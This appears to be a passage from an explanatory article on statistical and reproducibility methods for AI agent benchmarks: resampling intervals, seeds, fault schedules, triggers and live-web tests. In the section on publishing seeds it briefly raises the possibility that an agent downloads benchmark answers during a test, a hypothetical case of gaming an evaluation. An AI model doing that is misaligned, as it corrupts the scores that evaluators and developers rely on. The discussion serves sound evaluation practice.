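| 3 of 3 | 100–100% | 44–100% |
| 0 of 20 | 0–0% | 0–16% |
| 14 of 20 | 50–90% | 48–85% |

In simulations based on DigiWorld data with three runs per configuration, the textbook interval contained the true success rate only 25% of the time, and the Wilson interval about 95%. The textbook interval did so badly because agents usually either passed all three attempts at a configuration or failed all three.

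A Wilson interval suits repeated runs of one configuration, or single runs of independently drawn configurations of one scenario. It isn't suitable for a whole benchmark's pooled runs, because runs of the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together. For that, D'Oro and colleagues resample the results at each level of the test:

1. Within each app, draw as many scenarios as the app has, at random and with repeats allowed.
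2. For each scenario drawn, redraw the data profiles, themes and other varied features in the same way.
3. Redraw the runs of each configuration.
4. Average the results within each app, then across apps.
5. Do all this 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the averages is the interval.

On simulated benchmarks with a known true score, resampling only the runs gave an interval that contained the true score 17% of the time. Resampling the configurations as well raised this to 56%, and also resampling the scenarios raised it to 95%.

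Whether to resample scenarios depends on the claim. An evaluator who wants to say how an agent does on phone tasks of this kind in general has to allow for the chance that other scenarios would have been harder. Mahmud and colleagues make a claim only about their 54 tasks, so they keep the tasks fixed and resample just the runs. The full method can also produce intervals that are wider than necessary. This happened in another set of D'Oro and colleagues' simulations, where scenarios differed less and the intervals contained the true score every time.

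An interval therefore means little unless the evaluator states what they resampled. *When the World Is the Test Suite* gives the example of PLCWorld, whose intervals cover variation between tasks but not between repeat runs of the whole process.

### Repeating an episode or reproducing a conclusion

Someone checking a result might try to recreate the same episode, with the same apps, data and faults, to find out why an agent failed or whether a task was broken. They might instead draw new configurations from the same generator to see whether the conclusion still holds.

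A test can pass one of these checks and fail the other. If an evaluator uses one unlucky seed, anyone who repeats the test with that seed will probably get the same misleading result. This could have happened with two of AndroidWorld's tasks. By contrast, Mahmud and colleagues fixed no seed when they generated their rewritten projects, so nobody can regenerate the same ones from a seed. They say reproducing their work means drawing 20 new versions of each task and finding the same effects.

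If two teams each run 100 fresh configurations and each score has a standard error of 4.6 points, the scores can easily differ by up to 13 points by chance. The teams should therefore agree in advance on what counts as the same conclusion, such as a drop of at least ten points, and use enough runs to detect it.

The choice of tasks also matters in Mahmud and colleagues' results. The largest average drop on rewritten code was 6.7 points, for Claude Opus 4.5 in a simple agent program called mini-SWE agent. Three of the 26 tasks accounted for about two-thirds of it. The drop might well recur with new rewrites of the same tasks, but it might not with a different set of tasks.

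### What a seed leaves open

Reusing a generator's seed can send the courier to the second door every time, but the courier may still take a different route. The language model controlling the courier also picks words at random, often on a company's servers, and the generator's seed doesn't affect those choices.

Even with that randomness turned off, small differences in rounding, hardware and how servers group requests can change a model's output. When Bjarnason and colleagues repeated each set-up ten times, the gap between the best and worst run ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the scores varied at least as much with the randomness turned off.

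Episodes can differ even when their scores match. In an example from *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, repeated runs took different paths but got nearly identical scores because the checker scored those paths the same.

To make an episode as repeatable as possible, evaluators need to record:

| Record | Reason |
|---|---|
| Versions of the generator, environment and grader | After an update, the same seed may produce a different task |
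| Seeds | They fix the environment's random choices |
| Planned and actual perturbations | The agent's actions can change which faults occur |
| Exact model version, instructions, tools, limits and reasoning setting | Each can change the score |
| Random state at every saved point | A seed gives only the start of a random sequence, not how far the program has got |

Version details are easy to lose. Dong and colleagues recommend tracking the versions of tasks, environments and graders, but they recorded one of their two AI reviewers only as a Claude Sonnet model, without the version.

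The faults that occur matter because they can differ a lot from those planned. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, permanent wrong answers had a 12.5% chance of selection but made up 28.9% of the faults that occurred, partly because agents kept calling tools that appeared to work. No fault occurred in 12.2% of the runs in the fault condition, and excluding those runs increases the measured loss from 60% to 67%.

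### The same schedule, different faults

Suppose a test schedules the third tool call to fail. One agent searches for a flight, books it and pays, so its payment fails. Another searches, checks the calendar and then books, so its booking fails. The two agents face different problems even though they had the same seed and schedule.

*Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) calculates a separate seed for each possible fault from details such as the task, the trial and the step number. This makes the fault schedule repeatable, but a fault at step three can still affect a payment for one agent and a booking for another. The calculation also includes the method under test, which seems to conflict with the paper's aim of giving every method the same faults.

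Triggers tied to the clock cause a similar problem. If the courier's office moves after 60 seconds, a fast courier may already have delivered the parcel, while a slow one is still in the lobby. Outages and queues at the model provider can also shift the timing. To keep these delays from counting against the agent, Froger and colleagues pause Gaia2's clock during each model response, then move it forward by the time the response should have taken.

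Evaluators can avoid most of this by tying the change to something the agent does. In a Gaia2 task that Jung and colleagues describe, the agent fills a shopping cart, creates a party event, asks a friend to confirm and reports to the user. One second after the report, the friend replies that she wants only items under $13 and a Saturday date. Every agent that sends the report therefore gets the reply at the same stage of the task, however long it took to get there.

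If an agent never sends the report, the change doesn't happen, so evaluators should publish the share of runs in which it did. A clock is still the right trigger when speed is part of the test, as in Gaia2's deadline tasks.

### Should evaluators publish their seeds?

Published seeds let other people inspect the tasks, find broken ones and recreate episodes. They also make it harder for an evaluator to cheat. Scores differ from seed to seed, if only by chance, so someone who tried many seeds and reported only one could make an agent look better or worse than it is.

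Publishing tasks lets developers train on them, deliberately or not. An agent with internet access may also find the answers during the test. Epoch AI, a research organisation that reviewed OSWorld, notes that a model could download parts of the correct final files because the benchmark is public, though it knew of no case where this had happened. Blocking outside websites prevents such searches, but not earlier training. Evaluators can check for leaked seeds by comparing scores on public and fresh seeds, although small tests often miss leaks.

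Timing resolves most of the conflict. Evaluators can keep the seeds secret during a round of testing, publish them afterwards with the results, and draw new ones for the next round. To prove that they did not pick the seeds after seeing the scores, they can first publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the list. Anyone can later check that the list matches it. (The list needs some random padding, or someone could guess short seeds and test them against the fingerprint.)

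This arrangement also makes it safer to share full records of past runs, which *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* recommends so that other groups can spend their money on new perturbations. Publishing the records of a fixed benchmark reveals solutions to tasks that will be used again. New seeds make most of those solutions useless, but developers can still practise on the generator if it is public.

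### Why not just use the live web?

Real websites are as realistic as a test can be, and they change without anyone having to build a generator. But evaluators can't control or undo the changes. *WebForge* (2026) cites a finding that 12% of a sample of tasks from one web benchmark expired within a year.

Even a benchmark that runs mostly on a virtual computer can change over time. Epoch AI found that about 10% of OSWorld's tasks relied on live data from the internet. One task is to find the cheapest hotel in New York for the following weekend. Its checker looks for elements at exact positions in TripAdvisor's page code, so no agent can pass if TripAdvisor rearranges the page.

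OSWorld's maintainers had also changed most of its task instructions in a major update in July 2025, and by the time of the review they had altered about another 10%. Epoch AI estimated that about 10% of the tasks still had serious errors. Correcting errors improves a test, but if a correction makes an impossible task possible, later models can score higher without being any better. Changes to 10% of the tasks can move a score by up to ten points, so OSWorld scores from different dates can be compared reliably only if they come from the same version.

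Live benchmarks can also split into incompatible versions. WebVoyager has 643 tasks on 15 live websites. *RMSWeb* (2026) updates expired dates and keeps 588 tasks, while *Back to Basics* (2026) keeps 536. That reduction alone raised the score of the agent in *Back to Basics* from 60.3% to 69.2%. Removing impossible tasks is reasonable, but *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) objects that many of the 55 tasks one earlier group excluded as impossible were only difficult.

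Testing can change how a live site behaves. In *Back to Basics*, sites showed more bot checks as requests from one address increased. When using another benchmark, the researchers therefore ran one episode at a time on each site, with two-minute breaks. Without such precautions, an agent tested late in the day might do worse only because other agents had been tested before it.

*TimeWarp* (2026) points out that important changes to websites usually take a long time, so evaluators measuring adaptation would have to repeat their tests over long periods. The correct answer to a task may also change in the meantime. With a seeded test, evaluators can make the change right away and run the unchanged version beside it as a control.

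Live tests are still worth running to see whether an agent that does well in generated environments also copes with real ones. *RMSWeb* runs all its models within the same period so that they face roughly the same websites. To compare results across months, evaluators can run the same older agent, unchanged, each time. If its score falls by more than chance would explain, say from 60% to 52%, the websites have probably become harder, and evaluators need to account for that when they interpret a new agent's score.
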